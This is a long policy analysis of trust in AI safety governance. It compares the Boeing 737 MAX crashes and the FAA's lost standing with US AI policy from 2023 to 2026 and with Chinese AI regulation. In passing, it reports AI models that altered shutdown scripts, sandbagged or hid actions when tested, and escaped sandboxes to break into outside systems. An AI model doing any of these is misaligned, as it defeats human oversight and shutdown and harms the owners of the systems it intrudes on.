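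The last of these also makes silence harder to interpret. China's withholding of records after COVID-19 is weaker evidence of how it would handle an AI accident than it may seem, because no government wants to be blamed for a pandemic and many would be tempted to do the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that China would hide a serious AI accident, and that 90% of governments that would hide one would have withheld early COVID-19 records in China's place, as would 60% of governments that would report one. Learning that China withheld the records should then raise the observer's estimate only to 60%.

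Nobody appears to have measured whether a country's conduct in an epidemic predicts its conduct after an AI accident, or whether an epidemic changes how far other governments trust the country on AI. Testing the prediction would require several serious AI accidents in different countries. The effect on trust would be easier to study. Researchers could remind half of a group of officials about the missing Wuhan data, not mention it to the other half, and ask both halves about an AI agreement with China. Without such a study, the claim that COVID-19 has damaged China's standing on AI is a plausible guess.

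A country's measles record is very little evidence of how it would act on AI. Vaccination rates depend on parents, schools and local clinics, and Canada's loss of the same measles elimination status is not a good reason to doubt its word on AI. Kennedy's treatment of the CDC is more relevant, since an AI agreement would rely on government experts whose findings their superiors might not like. But the coroner and the state health departments have no obvious equivalent in AI, where most of the information about an accident would belong to the company where it happened.

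The withdrawal from the WHO bears on AI more directly. The same president is in office, and his objection to a "globalist scheme of control" over AI closely resembles the case against the health amendments. The United States left the WHO to work with countries one at a time, and it has likewise agreed to discuss AI incidents with China through a bilateral channel. Other governments can reasonably expect it to resist an international AI agency and to be more open to arrangements it negotiates itself. They also have to plan for the next administration, which may want such an agency.

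## The Boeing 737 MAX crashes: how a company's failure damaged its regulator abroad

Boeing caused much of the damage to the American government's standing in aviation, whereas in global health the government damaged its standing through its own decisions. Boeing told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, too little about a piece of flight-control software. After two crashes killed 346 people, governments that had relied on the FAA for decades stopped waiting for its judgment.

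### One certificate for many countries

Only a few countries build airliners and have agencies able to assess them. Claims Journal's *Boeing Max Crisis Ruins Credibility of the FAA* (2019) describes regulators around the world as routinely adopting the FAA's approvals. They usually followed the FAA on safety alarms too. When batteries on Boeing's 787 caught fire in 2013, foreign authorities largely followed the United States, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Across the globe, a question of air safety becomes a question of American leadership* (2019).

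This deference saved money, because an agency could check the FAA's results without repeating its work. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which oversees Airbus, has had a formal agreement with the FAA since 2011. EASA's *EU - USA Bilateral Agreement* sets out several routes to approval. In the simplest, one agency's certificate is valid in the other's territory without the second agency's technical involvement. For more complicated products, the second agency does its own review.

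EASA reviewed the 737 MAX before the plane entered service in 2017. Its staff concentrated on the new features they had been told about, such as the engines and cockpit displays. According to EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021), nobody had adequately flagged the software behind the crashes as new or critical.

The FAA had delegated much of the certification to Boeing employees authorized to act on its behalf. Most aviation authorities delegate in this way. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by an international panel called the Joint Authorities Technical Review, found that delegation does not in itself make aircraft less safe if the regulator supervises it properly. But the FAA had too few specialists involved with the MAX, and some of its engineers had little experience with key parts of the design.

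### What Boeing left out

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. The plane had two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly.

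On October 29, 2018, the 737 MAX's flight-control software, MCAS, pushed the nose of Lion Air flight 610 down more than 20 times before the plane crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people aboard. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after a similar failure on March 10, 2019, killing 157.

Democratic staff in Congress spent 18 months investigating. Their report, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), accuses Boeing of a "culture of concealment" and gives several examples:

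- In 2013 Boeing planned to describe MCAS as part of an existing function, to avoid closer FAA scrutiny and extra pilot training. A Boeing employee who represented the FAA agreed.
- In 2016 an employee with the same role raised concerns inside the company about faulty sensor data and repeated activation, but did not pass them on to the FAA.
- A Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds.
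- Boeing kept delivering planes after it knew that an alert for disagreement between the two sensors did not work on most of them.

The law did not require Boeing to share the simulator result. The FAA had some knowledge of MCAS, but the joint review found that separate groups at the agency had received information about it in fragments, and that Boeing had not updated some certification documents after making the software more aggressive. The FAA board that decided on training did not fully understand MCAS because the draft pilots' manual no longer mentioned it.

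After the Lion Air crash, the FAA reviewed its own work on MCAS and concluded in a February 2019 draft that Boeing had broken no rules. Foreign governments therefore had reason to doubt the rules and the FAA as well as Boeing.

### Three days in March 2019

Foreign regulators still deferred to the FAA after the first crash. On November 7, 2018, the FAA issued an emergency directive telling pilots how to respond to the fault, and EASA published it the same day.

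China was the first country to ground the MAX after the second crash, on March 11, 2019, and Indonesia followed about nine hours later. The same day, the FAA notified other countries that the MAX could keep flying. Singapore, Australia, Britain, France and Germany banned it on March 12, and EASA followed that evening. At 6:10 p.m. in Washington, the FAA repeated that it had no basis for a grounding. About 25 authorities had acted by then, although most had waited for the FAA when the Boeing 787 was grounded in 2013. Canada grounded the MAX on March 13, and the United States did so a few hours later. Japan, Mexico and others joined over the next five days.

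The FAA argued that it had no data showing that the plane was unsafe, and that no other authority had supplied any. EASA also had little data, but it cited its lack of direct access to the investigation as one reason for caution, along with the similarity between the crashes and a new model having crashed twice in less than six months. Regulators had long treated the FAA's continued approval as evidence that a plane was safe, but they stopped doing so after the second crash.

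China's ban was costly because its airlines had 96 of the planes, about a quarter of all those delivered. But China was also developing its own airliner and wanted recognition for its regulator, as the RAND engineer Chad Ohlandt noted in Fortune (2019). Bans by American allies were harder to attribute to rivalry. According to a commentary published by Zawya, once countries such as Britain and Canada had acted, it was harder to dismiss the suspicion that the FAA was refusing to ground the plane for the wrong reasons.

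The FAA changed its mind after a call with Boeing on the morning of March 13. Boeing showed that the two planes had flown similar paths, and that a part from the wreckage was in a position that allowed MCAS to activate. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's safety chief, then told the acting administrator that they needed to ground the fleet. President Trump announced the decision before the agency did. The FAA also cited new satellite data, but foreign observers could easily think the agency had waited for both the company and the president.

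### Letting other regulators in

The FAA's most convincing step toward repairing trust was to let other authorities examine its work. It set up the joint review with NASA and nine foreign regulators, including those of China, Indonesia and the European Union. Christopher Hart, a former head of the American accident investigation board, chaired it. The team spent two weeks reviewing certification records held by Boeing and made 12 main recommendations, which included having more experienced staff and protecting Boeing employees who act for the FAA from pressure.

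The FAA must have expected some criticism when it invited Chinese and European reviewers, but it probably did not have much more to hide. It limited the panel to examining the original certification of the flight controls and gave it no say in when the plane would fly again. The agency was less open with Congress. It refused to hand over a copy of its draft review of MCAS and only let congressional staff read it remotely.

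Claims Journal (2020) reported that the FAA kept all decisions about the software fix and stopped Boeing from approving newly built MAXs. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can move the flight controls without the pilot's input. It also gives the FAA more control over which company employees may act on its behalf and penalizes managers who interfere with those employees. These rules directly addressed the failures behind MCAS, but other governments still had to judge whether the FAA would enforce them.

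When the FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020, other regulators checked its work before clearing the plane themselves, according to Reuters' *As regulators prepare to weigh in on 737 MAX, FAA's global dominance fades*. Countries returned the plane to service in roughly the reverse order of their groundings.

| Authority | Grounded, March 2019 | Return to service |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 13 | November 2020 |
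| Brazil | 13 | November 2020 |
| Canada | 13 | January 2021 |
| European Union | 12 | January 2021 |
| Australia | 12 | February 2021 |
| Indonesia | 11 | December 2021 |
| China | 11 | Changes approved December 2021; passenger flights from January 2023 |

EASA spent 20 months on its own assessment, with its own flight tests and audits at Boeing and a supplier. It confirmed that the plane could fly safely without MCAS, reviewed the rest of the flight controls, and found that the problems in Boeing's safety analysis extended beyond MCAS. It also prohibited a type of precision approach that the FAA allowed, because simulator tests had not fully shown that the plane could fly it safely after a sensor failure. Patrick Ky, EASA's head, told the European Parliament that the 2011 agreement had gradually reduced his agency's role in American projects and that this would change, according to AIN's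 *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021).

China carried out its own test flight. Its delay is hard to interpret, because China was in a trade dispute with the United States and some analysts thought it might use the MAX as a bargaining chip. In March 2020 an unnamed industry official told Claims Journal that China intended to follow the FAA's lead.

China acted first in 2019, but EASA gained more influence from the crisis. Australia's regulator said it would take EASA's position into account, and Reuters reported that some agencies were waiting for EASA instead of copying the FAA. EASA had long experience with Airbus, and it published an account of what it had tested and why. The shift had begun before the crashes, and John Hansman, an aeronautics professor at MIT, traced it to the growth of Airbus and other manufacturers outside the United States.

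### How much deference has returned

On January 5, 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. Investigators found that the bolts meant to hold the panel were missing. The FAA grounded the affected planes the next day and kept them on the ground for about three weeks. EASA adopted the American order, but this grounded no EU airline's planes because none flew the affected version.

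The two agencies have since drawn closer. In 2024 they pledged to carry out a joint plan on certification, according to the FAA (2024). Shepardson reported for Reuters that in mid-2026 officials from both agencies described much better relations and said they were preparing a data-sharing agreement. These friendly statements are weak evidence of deference.

EASA's treatment of new Boeing planes is better evidence, and it suggests that its deference to the FAA has only partly returned. In 2021 EASA said it would examine the flight controls of the larger 777X more deeply because of the MAX. EASA and Boeing took almost two years to reach a compromise, according to Aviation Week's *EASA-Boeing Compromise Is A Positive Move For 777X*. EASA also made Boeing promise to protect the MAX 10 better against sensor failures, and then to change the MAXs already flying. The 777X, the MAX 10 and the smaller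 MAX 7 were all still awaiting certification in July 2026, according to Boeing's *Certification progress reported on 737 MAX models, 777-9* (2026). Not all the delay reflects distrust, since the two MAX models also had a problem with engine de-icing.

At home, the FAA has gone further in trusting Boeing again. In September 2025 it let the company resume issuing airworthiness certificates for some new MAX and 787 planes, with the FAA and Boeing alternating weeks. In July 2026 it let Boeing issue them for all new MAX and 787 planes, citing eight months of consistent production quality (FAA 2026). These certificates cover individual planes as they leave the factory, not new designs, so the FAA's decision doesn't show that other countries would again accept an American design approval without examining it closely.

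### How a company's fault becomes its government's

When a state certifies a product for export, it vouches for the product partly on the basis of information from the company. If the company hides a fault and the regulator misses it, foreign governments will have relied on a wrong certificate, and they have reason to doubt the agency's other certificates too. EASA examined the 777X, a different aircraft, more closely because of what it had learned about the MAX.

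A second regulator is a weak safeguard if it relies on the same information as the first. Suppose, as an invented example, that the FAA catches 80 of every 100 serious design faults. An equally good foreign agency that decided for itself what to examine might catch 16 of the remaining 20. If it examined only what the company pointed out, and the company pointed out none of those 20, it would catch none. The FAA and EASA both missed the flaws in MCAS in much this way.

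Boeing's concealment alone probably doesn't explain why the FAA lost so much standing. Investigators of the 2013 battery fires had also found inadequate testing, flawed assumptions and lax FAA oversight, yet foreign regulators kept following the agency. The FAA grounded the planes quickly in 2013 and 2024, but in 2019 it defended the MAX after other regulators had grounded it. The comparison is rough, because the MAX crashes killed 346 people and the other two failures killed nobody. But a government can decide how quickly to act on a warning, even though it can't always know what its companies are hiding.

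### AI has no common certificate

Governments have no established system for accepting one another's safety tests of AI models. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) lists government AI safety institutes in Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore and Canada, plus a similar office in the European Union. At the time, most international AI standards covered terminology or management, and those for testing the most capable models needed more work. The main standards bodies usually revise a standard only every five years, which is slow for AI.

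The institutes formed an international network in November 2024, without China. Its members have tested the same models together to see whether their methods give comparable results. This is necessary because a government has little reason to accept a foreign test unless it knows what the test measures, but it still falls far short of making one country's approval valid in another.

The United States therefore has less deference to lose in AI than it had in aviation. When Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed incidents in 2026, other governments could doubt American oversight, but they had not relied on an American certificate to admit the models. If the United States wanted other countries to accept its tests, it would have to answer for what its developers concealed, as it did for Boeing. Foreign institutes could limit that risk by choosing some of their own tests and questioning the developer's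 engineers directly, instead of relying on the developer's list of what was new.

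## The United States and AI safety from 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, two presidents have made American policy on AI safety mostly through executive orders, voluntary agreements and speeches, any of which a later president can drop without asking Congress. The FAA, by contrast, had a law and decades of practice behind it when Boeing misled the agency, and Congress could strengthen that law.

### Promises that lasted one term

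President Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. Its strictest rule covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, probably more than any public model had used by then. Their developers had to tell the government about the training and share the results of their safety tests. That week the administration also announced the US AI Safety Institute, a testing body in the Commerce Department. The United States and China both signed a declaration on the risks of the most capable models at Britain's Bletchley summit. By the following July, federal agencies had hired more than 200 people for AI work, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024). In November 2024 the United States hosted the first meeting of the international network of safety institutes.

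Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, the same day he ordered the withdrawal from the WHO. The reporting rule had lasted less than 15 months. Foreign governments could have expected this, because Republicans had promised it in their July 2024 platform. The revocation was therefore little evidence about American honesty, but it showed a limit of American law, which lets a president bind developers by executive order but not the next president. When the parties disagree about such an order, its chance of surviving an election is close to the chance that the president's party wins.

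Three weeks later, the United States refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, which about 60 countries, including China, signed. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The declaration had no legal force, so the refusal changed little in practice, but it showed that one administration's signature at Bletchley did not mean the next would sign at later summits. The refusal alone was weak evidence of indifference to safety. Britain also refused, partly because it thought the text said too little about national security, and a government that doesn't intend to follow a declaration avoids misleading others by not signing it.

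In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the safety institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but much of the institute's work continued. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the center early versions of their models for evaluation before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Evidently, an office can survive a change of party if the new government also finds its technical work useful. For a foreign safety institute, a working relationship with the center's engineers may be more dependable than a joint statement by two leaders. But the center's access to the models still depends on the companies' consent.

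Policy also shifted within Trump's term. In June 2026, apparently worried about cyberattacks, he ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before their release. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that in August the White House called in the leading developers to clear up confusion about the rules, which it was keeping private. By the end of September Trump was telling companies to police themselves. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes this as apparently going "in the other direction". Foreign governments had little time to respond to the June system, and they could hardly copy its rules while these were private.

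The speeches at the United Nations in September 2026 were more consistent with the administration's conduct since Paris, so other governments had good reason to believe them. Trump attacked a "globalist scheme of control", and his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", The Irish Times reported. Other governments can expect no American support for a global AI institution before January 2029, when Trump's term ends, but they can't infer anything about the next president. The speeches also did not rule out a deal with a single country, and Trump made a small one with China within days.

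### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On September 29, 2026, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name comes from Trump, who ordered federal agencies the same day to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had recently disclosed that their models had reached beyond their test environments. Five of the six were chief executives: Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, xAI's Elon Musk and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The sixth was OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

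1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and gets problems fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

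The accord is not legally enforceable, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* points out. Trump called it "morally binding". The companies promised to meet regularly to set standards and agreed that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time, according to the text in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

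Outside assessment is the part most likely to impress other governments, because it exposes a company to findings it may not like. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. A company could hire a lenient evaluator, and favorable reports on two companies might rest on quite different tests. The reports also go to the company's own board. A public promise constrains a company only if outsiders can notice a breach, and here the people best placed to notice one work for the company or under contract to it.

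The FAA also relied on Boeing's employees, but it could refuse to certify a plane. The accord gave no agency a similar power over AI models, and not every large American developer signed it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended the White House meeting but did not sign, though Microsoft had agreed in May to share its models with the Commerce Department's center.

The accord has one advantage over Biden's order in that a new president can't revoke a promise made by companies. The companies can still drop it themselves, and may do so under competitive pressure. If Congress later wrote the four layers into law, the companies would find it awkward to call them unworkable.

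On October 4, Trump followed the accord with a "Super Intelligence Force", a group of senior officials from several agencies. It has 120 days, until early February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. Its stated purpose is to keep the United States ahead.

### What Washington and Beijing wrote down

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, but neither government's account of the summit explicitly mentioned technology, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported that before Xi's return visit in September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is". Officials were meanwhile discussing AI risks, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026).

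At the September summit, the United States and China agreed in writing to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh of the eight. The White House fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), has nearly the same wording. Neither version defines an incident or sets a deadline for reporting one, whereas the nuclear convention of 1986 specifies which accidents it covers and what a government must report.

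Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi's view that the two countries should coordinate on AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but does not present this as an agreement. The White House had not released its own account by the next day, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

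American officials made larger claims to the press on November 20. Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" because super intelligence "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he did not explain what the guardrails would be or when negotiations would start. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. None of the written statements released after the talks included that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

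| Subject | Record of the agreement |
|---|---|
| Regular dialogue on AI | Written summaries by both governments, September |
| Channel for AI incidents | Written summaries by both governments, September |
| Use of the term "super intelligence" | White House fact sheet only; China's list still calls it "AI" |
| AI under human control | Chinese account of the November meeting, as Xi's own statement |
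| Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent's interview |
| Joint guardrails | Trump's press conference |

The disagreement over the name gives some reason for caution about the last two rows, because one side's report of an agreement proved a poor guide to what the other side then did. The White House reported that both leaders would use "super intelligence", but China's official accounts in September and November continued to use "artificial intelligence". Xi may have agreed out of politeness, or Trump's staff may have understood Xi to be agreeing to more than he was.

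Bessent's wording also varied, from "any military decisions" to "major" operations. An automatic air-defense system might break a rule about all military decisions but comply with one about major operations. In November 2024 Biden and Xi had agreed more narrowly that humans would control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published that agreement. Written agreement was also possible in Shenzhen, since Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a declaration on the day of the November meeting that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

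China also has reason to be cautious. Trump's party had just lost control of Congress, and Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that this left Trump less room to keep his promises.

### The case for staying ahead

The Trump administration holds that American influence over AI comes from having the best AI. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," Trump said of China in September. Bessent argued that strong American laboratories are the best defense against dangerous Chinese models, and that agreeing on military limits does not conflict with the AI race (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). Anyone who wants safe AI might reasonably prefer that the strongest systems belong to a country with a free press and courts that can rule against its government.

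Supporters can add that nobody could check whether China was complying with a limit. After the COVID-19 outbreak, China withheld records from experts it had admitted to Wuhan, and software is easier to hide than a live-animal market. If the United States had slowed down under an agreement and China had not, China would have taken the lead.

The US-China talks support part of this argument. China is negotiating on AI with the United States, which has revoked its own rules and opposes a UN framework that China says it would welcome. The most likely reason is that American companies build the strongest models, so an agreement without them would achieve little. The September summit is therefore good evidence that a lead in AI gets a country into negotiations. But a country can take part in negotiations without others accepting its terms. Also in September, more than 20 leaders backed the Norwegian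 and Finnish proposal for controls, and Trump had no rival proposal for them to support.

The importance of verification depends on how much the United States would lose if China cheated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States gains 1 from an agreement if China complies and loses 4 if China cheats. Signing makes sense only if the chance of compliance is above 80%, the point at which the expected gain (0.8 × 1) equals the expected loss (0.2 × 4). A halt to training stronger models might be like this, since a secret program could take the lead. If the loss from cheating were only 0.25, as it might be with an exchange of incident reports, any chance of compliance above 20% would be enough. The administration's objection is therefore strong against limits on capability that nobody can check, but weak against incident reporting, which the administration has accepted. It doesn't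 apply to rules for American companies, because the benefits of those rules to Americans don't depend on Chinese compliance.

Modest rules are also unlikely to make the United States lose its lead. Six companies have already promised internal controls and outside audits. If they are keeping that promise, a law requiring the same things should add little burden, so a large added burden would mean they are probably not keeping it. California has gone further than the federal government with a law that took effect in January 2026 and requires large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Trump was still claiming a large lead in November. That is only mild evidence, because the law is new and its demands are light, but no damage is visible so far.

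Industry's largest estimate comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group. In November 2025 it calculated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that the group expects from faster adoption of AI, on its own assumptions. It counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 alone, so the figure reflects the supposed burden of many state laws on every kind of business. It is almost no help in estimating what a few frontier developers would pay for safety audits.

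The administration has not always treated the lead as its highest priority. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 AI chips to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that by May 11, 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. Trump argues that China will otherwise make its own chips, and in November his government closed a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips abroad. Still, foreign governments have some reason to doubt that fear of losing the lead fully explains his resistance to safety rules.

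Bessent also told CNBC that AI-based attacks come from Chinese models. By then, American developers had disclosed that their own models had broken into other organizations' systems without permission. Those were accidents, not attacks that a government or criminal had ordered. They happened at the leading companies, so being ahead in AI does not protect against such accidents.

### Rules at home as something to offer

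Critics of self-policing want binding domestic rules first. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute favors compulsory audits for all frontier developers. Nat Purser of the institute said that more powerful models are harder to oversee, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Requiring audits at home could also support an international agreement, because a government that has made them work can show others what they cost and what they find, much as the American ban showed Europe that spray cans worked without CFCs.

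Domestic rules also determine what a government can promise. The United States can use its new channel to warn China about an incident only if it first learns of the incident. Some existing laws let it question companies, such as the consumer-protection law under which the Federal Trade Commission is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI. But there is no general federal law on frontier AI, and the government otherwise depends largely on what companies choose to disclose. The 1986 nuclear convention would have been little use if Soviet power plants had been free to hide accidents from their own government. A law requiring companies to report incidents would make the channel more useful than another summit would, whatever China decided to do.

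The record since 2023 gives this argument only partial support. Under Biden, the United States had an executive order, a safety institute and a visible role in international talks. It largely gave up that role after Trump took office, although its companies remained strong throughout, which suggests that technical strength alone did not produce the role. But Trump did not want it, so nobody can tell whether other countries would have refused to follow him. Biden's rules also did not persuade China to adopt matching ones, though 15 months was too short for a fair test.

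An AI law would also need competent inspectors before it gave foreign governments much reason for confidence. Until it had them, it would mainly show what the United States was willing to attempt. The Federal Aviation Administration had extensive legal powers and still missed the flaws in the 737 MAX, partly because it lacked specialists.

The administration has tried to limit existing AI rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws. In December Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court and withheld some broadband funds from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. The department joined xAI in suing over Colorado's AI law. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced that law with a weaker one based on notifying people, according to Broadband Breakfast's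 *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A foreign government considering California's rules as a model therefore has to consider whether the federal government will allow them to remain in force.

### What Congress had done by December 2026

Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by December 2, 2026 (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's order. The original version would have stopped states from adding their own requirements on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, Trahan published an outline of a new version that would allow stricter state laws. Obernolte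 had not agreed to the changes, according to Lau and colleagues.

Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027, after an election in which more than half of voters said in an NBC exit poll that AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice. A statute would be a more durable promise than anything the United States has offered on AI safety so far, because a president can't repeal one alone. The next president would still have some freedom. Trump withdrew the United States from the WHO even though Congress had brought it in, and an administration that dislikes a testing law can enforce it weakly.

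Trump has said he is open to "reasonable" regulation, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". With 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, Democrats would need at least four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. To override a veto, they would need 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators if every member voted. Republicans broke with the industry in the 99-to-1 vote of July 2025, but they were voting to keep state laws, which many of them find easier to support than creating a federal regulator.

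## China and AI safety: strict domestic rules and limited disclosure

China requires developers to register AI models with the authorities and get approval before releasing them, NDTV reported. Congress has not yet given any American agency the power to require this. Foreign governments can easily read China's rules, but they have much more trouble finding out what Chinese developers learn about the dangers of their own models.

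### What Beijing requires

Binding rules also require developers to label AI-generated content and report incidents. Reviewers for the *AI Safety Index* (2025), in which the American nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies, thought these duties gave Chinese companies stronger baseline accountability than Western ones on some indicators.

Most of this regulation concerns what reaches the public. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* describes extensive political and ideological controls on generative AI. In April 2026 regulators began a campaign against AI misuse that dealt mainly with deepfakes, fraud and disinformation, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. No Chinese law requires developers to test whether their models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons.

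China has started to regulate what AI systems do as well as what they produce. In May 2026, three agencies issued a policy on AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* reports that developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior by agents, and that users should keep the final say over decisions. China is also preparing a mandatory national standard for agent safety and a cybercrime law that would require companies to monitor their models and prevent people from using them to write malicious code.

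On September 14, 2026, the national standards committee TC260 published the third version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, guided the work, and companies and research institutes contributed, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The first version, in 2024, acknowledged that a future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. The second added a principle of preventing loss of control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

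The new version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), takes positions on AI risk that American safety researchers would mostly accept. It cites industry reports that some models altered shutdown scripts so that they could keep running, some detected that they were being tested and deliberately did worse or hid what they had done, and others broke out of isolation and into real outside systems to raise their test scores. It also warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, possibly beyond what people can foresee or control, and calls for work on shared rules for catastrophic risks.

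The framework is much weaker as a set of obligations. It creates no mandatory duties linked to what a model can do, according to an October 2026 analysis by the American research firm SemiAnalysis, which Reuters summarized in *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* (The Indian Express). Similarly, the committee warned in the 2025 version that open-source models would make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones, but its only remedy was to strengthen the assessment of how security flaws spread, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out.

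Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the regulator prefers annual updates to the framework over new binding law. Updates can be issued quickly, and the latest covers sandbox escapes from the same year. But no company has to follow the framework, so other governments can't treat it as a Chinese commitment.

### What developers disclose

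Concordia AI, a safety consultancy based in Beijing, found that five of China's ten leading AI companies reported safety evaluation results between June 2025 and May 2026. Concordia counted companies, so one result for one model was presumably enough for a company to be included. NDTV, which took the figure from The New York Times, does not name the ten companies or give Concordia's criteria for an evaluation.

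SemiAnalysis counted releases instead and got a far lower figure. It accepted only specific results for a named model, on subjects such as harmful output, privacy, resistance to attempts to bypass safeguards, or dangerous capabilities. It excluded developers' general claims that they had tested a model for safety.

| | Concordia AI | SemiAnalysis |
|---|---|---|
| What it counted | Companies | Model releases |
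| Sample | 10 leading companies | 857 releases by nine leading companies |
| Period | June 2025 to May 2026 | 2021 to September 15, 2026 |
| With published results | 5 (50%) | 31 (3.6%), nine of them at or before launch |

Both counts can be right, because a company that publishes one test and releases 100 models passes on Concordia's measure but scores close to zero on SemiAnalysis's. The lower figure probably understates how often today's leading models come with published tests, since the 857 releases go back to 2021, when few developers anywhere published them. SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests covering cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control, and this finding doesn't depend on the size of the sample.

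SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 releases, though the companies may have tested some of them privately. It gave no comparable figures for American developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind almost certainly disclose more, since they have published safety reports for some major launches, but the study doesn't show how much more.

Some American and European companies also disclose little. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in Europe. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer the institute's survey, and neither did xAI or Mistral, according to The Straits Times' *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think-tank warns*. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+.

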